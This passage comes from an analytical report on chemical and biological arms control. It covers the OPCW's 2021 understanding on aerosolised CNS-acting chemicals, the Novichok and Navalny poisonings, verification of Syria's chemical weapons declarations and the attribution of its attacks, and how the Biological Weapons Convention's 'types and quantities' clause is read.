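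Ending a hostage crisis on home territory is law enforcement under almost any definition. Survivors and relatives took Russia to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in 2011 that the decision to use the gas had not violated the right to life, but that the badly planned rescue had. The court was applying human rights law, so its ruling did not settle what the Chemical Weapons Convention allows.

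These drugs do not count as riot control agents under the convention. Tear gas irritates the eyes and airways for a short time, while fentanyl and its relatives act on the central nervous system and can stop a person breathing. The OPCW's scientific advisers consider such drugs safe under controlled medical conditions but think they can have a very low safety margin as an aerosol (OPCW, 2021). An anaesthetist adjusts the dose for one patient and watches the result. In a crowded hall, some people inhale far more than others, and people also differ in how much they can tolerate. The police also need the drug to work before a gunman can react, and a concentration high enough to incapacitate everyone in the hall that quickly is likely to kill some of them.

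States disagreed about whether the exemption covered these incapacitating agents. On the permissive reading, police may use any toxic chemical if its type and quantity suit the task. Critics replied that a chemical used to rescue people fails that test if it kills many of them. They also worried that an army could develop and stockpile an incapacitating weapon and call it police equipment. The State Department said it had long been concerned that some countries were doing this.

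Australia, Switzerland and the United States led the effort to close the gap, according to the Swiss government's *Understanding regarding the aerosolized use of central nervous system-acting chemicals* (2021). Their draft attracted 52 co-sponsors, and the states parties adopted it on 1 December 2021 as the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021). Under its main provision, aerosolised use of these chemicals "is understood to be inconsistent with law enforcement purposes".

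The decision therefore rules out a repeat of what Russian forces did in 2002. Police may still use tear gas, and hospitals are unaffected because the decision covers only law enforcement. It also notes that munitions and devices specifically designed to harm people with such an aerosol would be chemical weapons. The states parties asked the scientific advisers to keep the subject under review because the understanding rests on current science.

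The OPCW (2021) recorded 85 votes in favour, 10 against and 33 abstentions. Belarus, Bolivia, Cambodia, China, Iran, Laos, Nicaragua, Russia, Tajikistan and Zimbabwe voted against. India, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa were among those that abstained. The yes votes were an easy majority of those cast, but they came from fewer than half of the 193 states parties.

China, Iran, Russia and Syria objected in Iran's *Joint Statement on behalf of 4 Delegations* (2021). They argued that each state may choose its own methods of law enforcement as long as the types and quantities of chemicals fit that purpose, and that nothing in the convention outlaws aerosols of this kind. In their view, a decision that removes an existing right is in substance an amendment, for which the convention has a separate procedure. They concluded that the Conference of the States Parties had exceeded its powers and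 that its decision had no legal effect.

Russia's envoy, Alexander Shulgin, also complained that the decision did not name the chemicals it covered. He told TASS that there were about 10,000 such substances, with uses in agriculture, pharmaceuticals and other fields. This objection is weak because the decision doesn't restrict those uses, and the general-purpose criterion has never depended on naming chemicals.

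The argument about amendment is more serious. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which the four states invoked, a later agreement between the parties can guide how a treaty should be read, but it is hard to call a decision an agreement when ten parties voted against it. Supporters can answer that the treaty already requires the type of chemical to be consistent with the purpose, and that they only applied this requirement to one group of drugs. That seems the better reading of the text. Still, a government that voted against the decision can maintain that it never accepted that reading, and the OPCW has no court that could order it to comply.

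### Novichok

Novichoks are a family of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed in secret late in the Cold War. The convention's original schedules did not include them. In March 2018 someone used one in the English city of Salisbury against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia. Both survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a British woman, died after coming into contact with the poison months later. Britain and its allies blamed Russia, which denies responsibility.

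The ban covered the attack even though the agent was not on any list and Britain and Russia were at peace. But its absence from the lists did affect verification. A plant that made a few kilograms of a Schedule 1 nerve agent for protective research would have had to declare it and accept inspectors, but could have made as much of a Novichok agent for that research without declaring it.

In November 2019 the states parties agreed by consensus to add several groups of these chemicals to Schedule 1, the first change to the schedules since the convention entered into force. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands made one proposal, and Russia made another. The changes took effect in June 2020.

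That August, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell seriously ill on a flight in Siberia. The OPCW reported in October that his blood and urine contained signs of a nerve agent similar in structure to those the states parties had just added to the schedules, but not itself listed. At the 2021 conference, 45 states pressed Russia for answers about the poisoning. *OPCW*, The Trench's summary of that session, quotes Britain's reply to Russia that it was "not credible" that Russia could not investigate a poisoning on its own soil.

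### Epibatidine

Navalny recovered, returned to Russia and died in an Arctic prison colony in February 2024. Two years later Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that he had been killed with epibatidine, a toxin found in South American frogs.

Chemists have made epibatidine in laboratories since the 1990s, hoping to find new painkillers. The Director-General told the Executive Council that they abandoned the research because the toxin was too poisonous and a safe dose too hard to control. Epibatidine is more toxic than the nerve agent VX, which is on Schedule 1, but it is not on any schedule.

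The five governments gave their reasons in the Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026). National laboratories had found epibatidine in samples from Navalny's body. The samples had been smuggled abroad, according to Meduza's *Scientists in five European countries confirmed that Alexey Navalny was killed* (2026). Epibatidine does not occur naturally in Russia, and its effects matched the reported symptoms. The governments argued that, because Navalny died in prison, the Russian state had the means, motive and opportunity to poison him.

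The statement contains no laboratory data, so outsiders have to trust the five governments on the chemistry. If the chemistry is right, the rest of the argument is strong, though circumstantial. A prisoner in a remote Arctic colony could hardly have obtained a rare toxin, and an outsider would have struggled to give him one without official help.

Russia had said Navalny died of natural causes. Its officials dismissed the new finding as "necro-propaganda". The Nation Thailand's *European allies say Navalny was poisoned by dart frog toxin* (2026) cites TASS reports that called it Western propaganda. Over the next three weeks, Russia also sent the OPCW three diplomatic notes, which the OPCW circulated to all states parties.

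The five governments called the killing a breach of both conventions. Because epibatidine is a frog toxin, this raised the question of whether the Chemical Weapons Convention applied as well as the Biological Weapons Convention. The Director-General replied on 2 March that any use of a toxic chemical to kill or harm people through its toxicity is a use of chemical weapons, whatever the chemical's origin or method of production. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers epibatidine made in a laboratory as well as the toxin taken from frogs. Its Schedule 1 already includes ricin, which comes from castor beans, and saxitoxin, which comes from algae. The Director-General added that states could also take up the matter under the biological treaty.

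This settled how the law would classify such a killing, but the Director-General did not say that one had happened, and referred to the toxin as "reportedly identified".

### Wide coverage, little detection

Because the ban already covered epibatidine, the Director-General could answer the five governments 16 days after they wrote. By contrast, states took nearly 21 months after the Salisbury attack to agree to list Novichok agents, and the change took effect six months later.

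But a wide definition does little to help detect a poison before it is used. The Ukrainian grenades were discovered after they had landed near soldiers, and the other poisons after people had collapsed or died. Routine inspection had little chance of finding them earlier. States must tell the OPCW which riot control agents they hold, but not how much, and knowing the quantities would be little help anyway because police stocks are lawful. A laboratory with a few milligrams of epibatidine for pain research has nothing to declare. Even the requirement that quantities fit the purpose would not expose a security service that secretly wanted those milligrams for a murder, because the amount would be the same.

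Listing a chemical helps somewhat. A state that makes a Novichok agent for research must now declare it, and a hidden stock, once found, is easier to call a violation. But a state that intends to use the agent for assassination will presumably not declare it. Governments have had to rely on intelligence, forensic chemistry and their own investigations, which are slow. In July 2026, eight years after Salisbury and more than two years after Navalny's death, Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over the Novichok agent and the poison it believes killed Navalny, as reported in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026).

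## Syria's declarations and the attribution of its attacks

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin landed in Ghouta, a rebel-held area on the edge of Damascus. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) puts the number of dead at about 1,400. UN inspectors already in the capital to investigate earlier allegations took samples and confirmed the sarin, but had no mandate to say who fired the rockets.

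The United States threatened to bomb Syria in response. Russia, Syria's main ally, then helped arrange an alternative in which President Bashar al-Assad's government would join the Chemical Weapons Convention and give up its arsenal. Syria acceded on 14 September 2013 to avoid the air strikes (Associated Press, 2026).

States that join after 2007 must destroy their weapons on terms that the OPCW's Executive Council sets, and the terms for Syria were unusually strict. Inspectors could visit any site that another member identified as part of the programme, unless the Director-General thought the visit unwarranted. This came close to a standing right of challenge inspection. The UN Security Council endorsed these terms in resolution 2118 and threatened measures if Syria did not comply, but imposing them would require a new resolution, which Russia could veto.

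Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and precursors. It disclosed 41 facilities at 23 sites, according to Al-Bab (2025), a website on Middle Eastern affairs. The OPCW now counts 26 declared locations, probably because Syria later amended its declaration. The last of the declared chemicals left Syria by sea in June 2014. An American crew destroyed the most dangerous ones aboard a ship in the Mediterranean, and plants in several countries destroyed the rest. Inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared.

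This disarmament, carried out during a civil war, removed most of what Syria could have used to make sarin on a large scale. But the OPCW could verify only the destruction of what Syria had declared.

### How the OPCW tested the declaration

In 2014 the OPCW set up a Declaration Assessment Team to establish what Syria had left out of its declaration. The team asked for production records, interviewed scientists and officers from the programme, and took samples at the sites. The evidence is most useful in combination. If an engineer says that a workshop never handled nerve agents, but a swab from the drain contains breakdown products of sarin, the team can ask the engineer to account for the result.

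Al-Bab (2020) reports that laboratories testing a sample from Barzah, a research centre in Damascus, found a Schedule 2 chemical which "could be the primary hydrolysis product" of a Schedule 1 chemical, meaning the main substance that forms when water breaks that chemical down. Syria promised to look into the matter, but two years later it still had not given the OPCW an adequate explanation. The trace was a good reason to ask questions, but inspectors could not tell from it how much of the original chemical Syria had made, or when.

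Another dispute concerned a plant that Syria had declared as a production facility while insisting that it had never made or filled weapons there. The OPCW's evidence, including samples, pointed to nerve agents. Syria had declared the building but, in the OPCW's view, lied about what happened inside it, which made the declaration incorrect as well as incomplete.

Inspectors also struggled to draw up a material balance for munitions. Reuters reported in 2017 that Syria had not accounted for at least 2,000 chemical bomb casings. Syria said it had converted them to conventional weapons and then used or destroyed them. That might have been true of some, since the air force was dropping many conventional bombs. But an exploded bomb leaves no casing to count, and without reliable records the inspectors could neither accept nor disprove this explanation.

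The team opened an "outstanding issue" for each such gap or contradiction. By September 2021, according to Al-Bab (2021), Syria had amended its declaration 17 times and 20 issues remained open. In March 2026 the OPCW put the total since 2014 at 26, of which Syria had resolved seven and 19 were still open. The number open was the same as in November 2020 because inspectors had opened as many issues as they closed in between.

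Some of Syria's omissions may have been honest, since officials forget things and wars destroy archives, so an open issue does not prove that Syria hid a weapon. Syria's tendency to amend its declaration after inspectors had found something, much as Iraq had done in the 1990s, is harder to excuse. Each amendment gave the inspectors less reason to trust the rest of the declaration.

Syria also slowed the work. From 2021 it refused a visa to one of the team's experts, which delayed the next full round of talks for well over a year. In July 2021 it told the OPCW that Israeli missiles had hit an underground site at al-Nasiriyah, a former production facility. It said the strike had destroyed two chlorine cylinders that were evidence in the investigation of an attack at Douma. Inspectors had last seen those cylinders about 60 kilometres away and had told Syria not to move them.

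### Chlorine

In the spring of 2014, while ships were carrying Syria's sarin precursors out of the country, villagers in the north reported that helicopters were dropping cylinders of chlorine. Syria could legally buy chlorine, which waterworks use to kill bacteria. Because chlorine is not listed in the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, Syria did not have to declare its stocks, and inspectors had no routine way to check where they went.

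Listing chlorine on Schedule 3 would not have solved this. Syria would have had to report its chlorine production and trade, but not what each waterworks did with its supply. A town uses far more chlorine than an attack requires, so the loss of a few cylinders would hardly show up in national figures.

Under the general-purpose criterion, a chlorine cylinder from a waterworks becomes a chemical weapon once someone intends to use it in an attack, but outsiders usually learn of that intention when the attack happens.

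A later demand shows how awkward this is to enforce. In July 2020 the Executive Council told Syria to declare all its remaining chemical weapons, including any "chlorine that is not intended for purposes not prohibited under the Convention", meaning chlorine that Syria intended to use as a weapon. Syria could hand over sarin and claim that the stock was a forgotten remnant, but to declare chlorine it would have to admit that intention, because only the intention made the chlorine illegal.

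Proving a chlorine attack is difficult too, because chlorine disperses quickly and many household products contain it. Investigators therefore look for less common compounds that form when concentrated chlorine gas reacts with wood or soil, and compare these findings with cylinder wreckage, medical records and witness accounts.

### From "what happened" to "who did it"

States gave these questions to different bodies, largely because they found it much easier to agree on investigating an attack than on naming the attacker.

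The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission, set up in 2014, establishes whether someone used a toxic chemical as a weapon, but not who used it. Its members often could not reach the site, so they interviewed survivors and doctors in neighbouring countries and received samples that others had collected. In March 2026 the mission was still working on 16 reported incidents.

In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously created a Joint Investigative Mechanism of the UN and the OPCW to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. It blamed Syrian government forces for three chlorine attacks in 2014 and 2015, and for the sarin attack that killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. It blamed the jihadist group Islamic State for two attacks with mustard gas.

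The disarmament of 2014 unintentionally provided evidence for the Khan Shaykhun case. OPCW laboratories had samples of the sarin precursor that Syria had surrendered, and chemists found that its impurities matched those in samples from the town. This made it much harder to argue that a rebel group had made the sarin in its own workshop, though it did not identify a pilot.

Russia rejected the findings, and in October and November 2017 it vetoed the renewal of the mechanism's mandate. The mechanism closed, and for seven months no international body had the specific task of identifying who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria.

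Britain and its allies then took the matter to the OPCW, where no state has a veto. In June 2018 the Conference of the States Parties voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW's staff identify the perpetrators of attacks in Syria. The resulting Investigation and Identification Team takes up cases where the OPCW has already found that an attack happened or probably happened, and where the joint mechanism had not issued a report.

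The team's standard of proof is "reasonable grounds to believe", which requires enough reliable and consistent information for a sensible person to reach the conclusion. UN inquiries commonly use this standard. It is well below the "beyond reasonable doubt" required in criminal trials. The team cannot convict anyone, but it passes its evidence to a UN body that prepares material for prosecutors.

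By January 2026 it had published five reports on seven incidents.

| Attack | Chemical | Whom the team held responsible | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marea, 1 September 2015 | Mustard gas | Islamic State | February 2024 |
| Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | Chlorine | Syrian air force | January 2026 |
| Ltamenah, 24 March 2017 | Sarin | Syrian air force | April 2020 |
| Ltamenah, 25 March 2017 | Chlorine | Syrian air force | April 2020 |
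| Ltamenah, 30 March 2017 | Sarin | Syrian air force | April 2020 |
| Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force | April 2021 |
| Douma, 7 April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force | January 2023 |

In all six cases against the government, the use of aircraft is the strongest evidence tying it to the attack. Rebels might have stolen a chlorine cylinder, but they had no air force. Once investigators had established that a helicopter or jet had dropped the weapon, the only remaining suspects were the government and its allies, and flight records and witness accounts could narrow the choice further.

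The Kafr Zeita report shows how detailed these findings can be. The team concluded that a helicopter controlled by the Tiger Forces, an elite government formation, dropped at least one yellow cylinder between 19:00 and 19:40. The cylinder hit a cave system, and the gas injured 35 people the team could identify and affected dozens more. By the time the report came out, Assad had fallen, and the new authorities had given investigators access to Syrian territory and original documents. But this was more than nine years after the attack, and even the team's quickest report came about three years after the attack it covered.

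### What followed from the findings

If the Ltamenah report was right that the Syrian air force dropped sarin in March 2017, then Syria still had sarin, or the means to make it, almost three years after giving up everything it had declared. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah, declare any others it still held, and resolve the outstanding issues, but Syria did none of these.

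In April 2021 the Conference suspended some of Syria's rights, its first such action against any member. The human rights advocate Fadel Abdulghany stresses how limited the penalty was in *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights in the Organisation for the Prohibition*. Syria could no longer vote, stand for the Executive Council or hold office in the OPCW's governing bodies. It could still attend meetings and submit papers, and it remained bound by all its obligations. The suspension can't have mattered very much to a government that was fighting for survival and had Russia's protection in the Security Council.

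### The objections, and Douma

Assad's government consistently denied using chemical weapons and said its opponents had invented or staged the attacks. Russia supported it with arguments about both the law and the evidence.

On legal grounds, Russia argued that only the Security Council may assign blame for such attacks, and that the Conference had rewritten the convention by majority vote. Xinhua's *China calls for early resolution of Syrian chemical weapons issue* (2026) reports that China's envoy raised a similar concern in June 2026, complaining that some of the OPCW's accountability bodies had exceeded their mandates. Supporters of the team reply that the convention requires the Conference to review compliance and to act when a member breaks the rules, which is hard to do without finding out who broke them. Their argument seems right, although the convention does not mention such a team,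 and the states that voted against it have never accepted its authority.

Russia objected that investigators relied on samples and witnesses from rebel areas, supplied by people who wanted the government blamed. The objection has some force, because a laboratory can show that soil contains sarin but can't show who collected it. The OPCW answered that it gave weight to accounts only where other evidence supported them, such as videos, satellite images or medical files. Syria was also partly responsible for the investigators' lack of access, since it refused to deal with the attribution team at all.

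The dispute was fiercest over Douma, the last rebel-held town in Ghouta. On 7 April 2018 residents there reported a gas attack, and a week later the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites in response. The Fact-Finding Mission reached the town two weeks after the attack. In March 2019 it reported that it had found no nerve agent but had reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon.

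Some OPCW staff disagreed. In an internal assessment that leaked in May 2019, Ian Henderson, an engineer who had worked on the case in Syria, wrote that the two cylinders had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. Later leaks revealed that another inspector had accused managers of editing an interim report in a way that misrepresented the evidence, and that toxicologists the OPCW consulted early on had doubted whether chlorine could explain the victims' symptoms. Russia and Syria concluded that rebels had staged the scene to provoke the air strikes.

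The OPCW's first reply focused more on the dissenters than on their arguments. An inquiry reported in February 2020 that the two inspectors had breached confidentiality. The Director-General said they knew only part of the evidence, because much of the analysis took place after they stopped working on the case. This may well be true, but it did not explain to outside readers why Henderson was wrong about the cylinders.

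In January 2023, the attribution team concluded that a government helicopter had dropped both cylinders and that the chlorine killed 43 people whom the team could name. For the investigation, outside specialists modeled how the cylinders struck the buildings and how the gas then spread, and the team reviewed about 70 samples and 66 witness statements. The team also examined the theory that rebels had staged the attack and found no solid evidence for it.

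On balance the finding looks sound. If the attack was staged, the rebels would have had to place the two cylinders and also either kill 43 people in some other way or bring their bodies to the building unnoticed. Testimony since Assad's fall also supports the OPCW. In January 2025, medics who had treated the victims told the news agency AFP that Syrian officials had pressed them to deny the attack to international investigators. The handling of the dissent still hurt the OPCW, because it left a reasonable technical objection without a detailed public answer for almost four years.

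### After Assad

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. Syria remained a state party with the same obligations, but its new government wanted the old programme exposed. The OPCW's Director-General, Fernando Arias, met the interim president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, in Damascus in February 2025, and inspectors began visiting sites the next month.

Besides the 26 locations Syria had declared, the OPCW had information on more than 100 others that might have had a role in the programme. By July 2025 its teams had visited only nine places, four declared and five suspected. Based on those visits, Director-General Arias stated in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 109th Session* (2025) that he had "no doubt" that the Assad government had continuously tried to mislead the OPCW about the extent of the programme. Arias also merged the assessment, fact-finding and attribution teams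 for Syria into one office, though each function kept its own mandate.

The new authorities gave the inspectors access to documents, experts and sites that they had lacked for a decade. In January 2026 officials handed over 34 sealed boxes containing more than 50,000 pages of documents. Inspectors also interviewed former weapons experts. At one site they found decaying barrels under the soil, and laboratories identified one chemical warfare agent in samples from August 2025 and a different one in samples from January 2026.

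Despite Syria's cooperation, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a military base near Aleppo before the OPCW could inspect them. Experts from the old programme had told the OPCW about the cylinders in August 2025. The area was too dangerous for an immediate visit, so the OPCW asked the authorities to leave them in place. When inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, they were gone. Syrian officials first said they did not know where the cylinders were. A day later, they said that someone had removed them on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. At the scrapyard, the team saw parts that might have come from gas cylinders.

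The Syrian army opened an investigation. Nothing made public so far suggests a cover-up, and a soldier clearing out a base may have mistaken 75 old cylinders for scrap metal. A ban based on purpose is hard to apply in practice here, because whether the cylinders were chemical weapons depended on what the previous government had intended them for, and much of the evidence of that intent disappeared with them.

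The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February caused further delay, and OPCW staff left Syria on 17 March. They returned in the spring, and in early May a team set out for several high-priority undeclared sites in central Syria and near the northern coast. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) announced that at several of the sites inspectors had found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, as well as chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of records. Some of the rockets were of the type that hit Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

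Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Analyzing 34 Sealed Boxes of Documents Handed Over from Syria* reports that a British diplomat told the Security Council the discovery disproved Assad's claim to have had no active programme after 2014. Strictly, old bombs in a store show only that Syria kept weapons it should have declared. The 2017 sarin attacks on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun are better evidence that it remained able to use sarin.

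Syria amended its declaration on 15 June 2026 to add a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions, and two storage sites, one at Homs and one at Al-Qutayfah, north of Damascus. On 9 July the Executive Council restored Syria's voting and other rights by consensus.

Syria had not met the original condition for lifting the penalty. The 2021 decision had required it to complete every measure that the Council demanded in 2020, and 19 issues were still open. Abdulghany explains that in November 2025 the Conference had allowed the Council to consider progress instead. This was sensible, since the penalty was aimed at a government that no longer existed and the new one was doing most of what the OPCW asked. But a future offender could cite the change as a sign that the OPCW will relax such conditions when politics favours doing so.

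In August, inspectors confirmed that the munitions in storage matched the new declaration and watched workers destroy 42 aerial bombs. The OPCW had last verified the destruction of chemical munitions from Syria in 2014. The bombs were in the convention's category three, which covers unfilled munitions and equipment for releasing chemical weapons (Al-Monitor, 2026).

Russia welcomed Syria's cooperation, but in the Security Council debate recorded in the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), its envoy said that Moscow still doubted whether the finds came from the former government. The envoy pointed out that armed groups had held much of the country at various times and that Islamic State had made and used chemical weapons. Both points are true, but they are a poor explanation for aerial bombs, because Islamic State had no air force to drop them. American diplomats identified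 the munitions awaiting destruction as M4000 bombs and Volcano rockets, similar to those used at Khan Shaykhun and Ghouta respectively.

Russia also objected to an October 2025 Council decision that allows faster destruction on the spot in exceptional cases, calling it a dangerous precedent. Safety and the preservation of evidence can conflict in such cases, because a leaking munition in an insecure building endangers everyone nearby but may also be evidence in a murder trial. The OPCW says that any plan for rapid destruction must preserve such evidence. Syria told the Security Council in September that it was preparing its first court hearing on the use of chemical weapons.

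On 23 November 2026, Syria's minister for emergencies, Raed al-Saleh, announced that the country had destroyed its first chemical missile under OPCW verification (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*, 2026). The next day, the OPCW's new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, spoke of "important progress" (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). When the Security Council last discussed the matter in September, 19 issues were still open.

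### What inspectors knew from outside

The OPCW was correct in its central judgement that Syria's declaration was neither accurate nor complete. It told its members this for years, based on a few samples, contradictory statements and missing records, while Syria and Russia called the judgement political. Once inspectors could travel freely, they found undeclared sites, munitions and chemicals within about a year of starting to look.

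Investigators had also been right to conclude from the attacks that Syria must have kept some of its M4000 bombs. Nobody outside the programme had seen a hidden store of them, but the investigators had recognised fragments at attack sites.

The OPCW could not find the weapons from outside Syria. The May discoveries depended on permission to enter, help from Syrian forces and information from inside the country. The OPCW knew from samples and inconsistencies that something was missing, but not which building it was in, and no state asked for a challenge inspection.

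Inspectors' access has not settled how much Syria hid, either. The OPCW warned for years that the open issues might involve large quantities of chemical agents, but so far its public reports mainly describe empty munitions, some precursor and the contents of a few barrels. The missing agents may be at sites that inspectors have yet to visit, since by May they had been to little more than 20. Assad's forces may have used them or secretly destroyed them. Israel bombed suspected chemical weapons sites after Assad fell, and may have destroyed both stocks and records. Some of the missing tonnes may never have existed except in faulty accounts. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told Arms Control Today that he did not expect the country ever to produce a 100 per cent accurate declaration.

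## The "types and quantities" clause and biological defence research

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention bans agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, and leaves states to argue about what counts as a justification. Quantity is part of the test even though the amount of a biological agent in a freezer today is a poor guide to how much its owner could have next month. Inspectors therefore have much less to measure than they did in Syria, where they could count bombs and weigh chemicals.

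### How the drafters arrived at the wording

Britain proposed most of the clause in July 1969. Its draft convention banned agents of types and in quantities that had no peaceful justification, and separately banned equipment designed for hostile use. According to Milton Leitenberg's *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*, the draft also banned "research aimed at production" of either. In an earlier working paper, Britain had proposed that civilian health authorities have access to any research that might arouse suspicion, with international investigation if required.

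The United States was deciding at the time how much of its germ warfare programme to keep. That October a National Security Council group asked officials to clarify the distinction between offensive and defensive research, according to a summary in the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. In November President Nixon gave up biological weapons and confined the programme to defence. *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which put his decision into effect, still allowed research into those offensive aspects of the agents "necessary to determine what defensive measures are required".

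The final treaty omitted Britain's proposed ban on research. In March 1971 the Soviet Union, which had wanted a single treaty on chemical and biological weapons, tabled a draft on biological weapons alone. In a written answer in Hansard (1971), the British minister Joseph Godber told Parliament that the final draft stemmed from this Soviet text but covered much the same ground as Britain's. However, the American and Soviet diplomats who wrote the agreed version had left out the word "research". Article I therefore bans development but not research, and states have never agreed where one ends and the other begins.

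The two superpowers submitted identical texts on 5 August 1971. The Office of the Historian's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, and Stockpiling of...* (1971) shows that negotiators then made three changes to the opening of Article I. They added "never in any circumstances", which rules out keeping germs for retaliation. They added "whatever their origin or method of production", so that toxins made by chemists are treated the same as those taken from plants. They also added "protective" alongside "prophylactic" in the list of permitted purposes. Under the August wording, a government could easily have defended work on vaccines, but it would have had to argue that testing a gas mask or a germ detector was "peaceful". Adding "protective" presumably made that argument unnecessary.

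### What the words require

Article I covers keeping an agent as well as making one, so a sample collected for peaceful purposes decades ago can be kept only if it still has a peaceful purpose. The article does not list use among the banned acts, but Tuzmukhamedov notes that three review conferences have reaffirmed that any non-peaceful use violates it.

The phrase "types and in quantities" is usually read to mean that the holder must be able to justify both the type and the quantity of a stock, and this is the only reading that makes sense of the treaty. Read very literally, the phrase could mean that a stock is illegal only if neither its type nor its quantity has a justification. A state could then keep tonnes of anthrax because vaccine researchers need some.

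The phrase "or other peaceful purposes" implies that prophylactic and protective work must be peaceful too. A vaccine can protect troops from an enemy's germs, but it can also protect them from germs their own side plans to release, and only the first is a permitted purpose. In 2001 a German campaign group, the Sunshine Project, argued that all vaccine research therefore has an offensive side. Leitenberg rightly rejects this argument, which would leave almost no prophylactic work permitted.

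In practice, the burden of proof falls on the accuser. The words "no justification" seem to put it on the holder, but the treaty sets up no body to which the holder must explain a stock.

A criminal court can make the holder of an agent justify having it, which the treaty cannot do. Britain copied the clause into its Biological Weapons Act, and in 2015 prosecutors in Manchester used it against a 16-year-old boy who had tried to buy 10 milligrams of abrin, a plant toxin, online. Arms Control Law's *On suicide, riot control and 'other peaceful purposes' under the BTWC* (2015) reports that his lawyers argued he wanted it for suicide, which they said was a peaceful purpose. The judge disagreed on the grounds that suicide is an act of violence. This gave "peaceful" a narrower meaning than the treaty's negotiators intended, since they had used it to mean the opposite of war. The ruling binds no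 other country, but it shows that 10 milligrams can be too much under this clause.

### Why the treaty gives no figures

Bacteria and viruses multiply, so a state with a live sample and suitable equipment can make a large stock when it wants one. Thirty doublings turn one bacterium into about a billion. A one-gram limit would therefore reduce what the state holds on the day of an inspection but do little to limit what it could hold later.

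Peaceful needs also vary too much for a single quantity limit. A hospital laboratory needs only a trace of a bacterium to identify an infection, while a company that makes vaccine from killed bacteria has to grow them in bulk. A limit high enough for the vaccine company would be far too high for a military laboratory with no patients and no products. *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969) noted that even a small weight of agent could infect an area of hundreds of square miles.

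This reasoning is weaker for toxins, which are poisons made by living things, because toxins cannot reproduce and so their quantity does not grow. The Chemical Weapons Convention's one-tonne ceiling already covers two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin. The biological treaty nevertheless applies the same test, without numerical limits, to both toxins and microbes.

### The separate rule for weapons

The second paragraph of Article I, which bans weapons and delivery equipment "designed" for hostile use, contains no exception for protective work and does not mention quantity. Christian Enemark, in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*, argues that "designed" refers to how an object is built, regardless of its owner's intent. On this reading, a state may not keep even one germ bomb to test a detector, although it may keep a small amount of anthrax to test a vaccine.

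James Leonard, who led the original American negotiating team, has argued for the stricter rule on the ground that if states could build delivery devices for defence, they could develop every component of a weapon and call the work defensive. The textual argument against it is that the paragraph covers only devices designed for "hostile purposes", and a government can say that it designed its device for a test. But an exact copy of an enemy's bomb has the enemy's design, so Enemark's reading seems better.

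### Smallpox

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. Most laboratories destroyed their samples or gave them up, and since the mid-1980s only two collections have officially remained. One is at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta, and the other is at the Vector institute in Siberia, where Russia moved it from Moscow in 1994.

Because Article I covers retention, both governments need a current reason to keep the virus. With no patients to treat, they argue that someone else might have a secret stock and that researchers need live virus to test vaccines, drugs and diagnostic kits. Keeping the virus for this research serves a protective purpose if the research is real and still necessary.

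The World Health Assembly, which governs the WHO, recommended in 1996 that both countries destroy their stocks in June 1999. It then postponed the date, and in 2002 it allowed them to keep the virus for research with no fixed deadline. Those who want the stocks destroyed argue that the research justification is weakening, because American regulators approved a first smallpox drug in 2018 and a second in 2021, and scientists know the virus's full genetic sequence. They also argue that an accident at either laboratory could cause the outbreak the research is supposed to prevent. Those who want to keep the stocks reply that nobody has been able to test the drugs on people with smallpox, and that the virus might become resistant to them.

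The quantity clause barely helps in assessing these stocks. The two collections together contain only several hundred samples, but destroying nine-tenths of them would achieve very little because a laboratory could regrow the virus from one vial. The legal case for the stocks therefore depends on the type of agent and the purpose of the research.

Small samples are also easy to lose. In 2014, American government scientists clearing out a storeroom near Washington found six forgotten vials of smallpox, apparently from the 1950s. The United States had no reason to hide them and did not know it had them. A material balance would not have revealed them, because nobody had a record of them to check against what was in storage.

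The smallpox stocks are unusual because the two holders have to account for their work to outsiders. A WHO committee reviews their research, and WHO teams visit both laboratories to check that the virus is safely contained. The Biological Weapons Convention requires no such reviews or visits for any agent. However, the WHO visits cover safety measures such as air filters and locks, so they can't establish what a government intends.

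### Three secret American projects

On 4 September 2001 the New York Times disclosed three classified American biodefence projects. RFE/RL (2001) reported that the White House acknowledged the research and called it purely defensive. Enemark cautions that the newspaper's reporters, who also wrote a book on the subject, are almost the only public source for the details.

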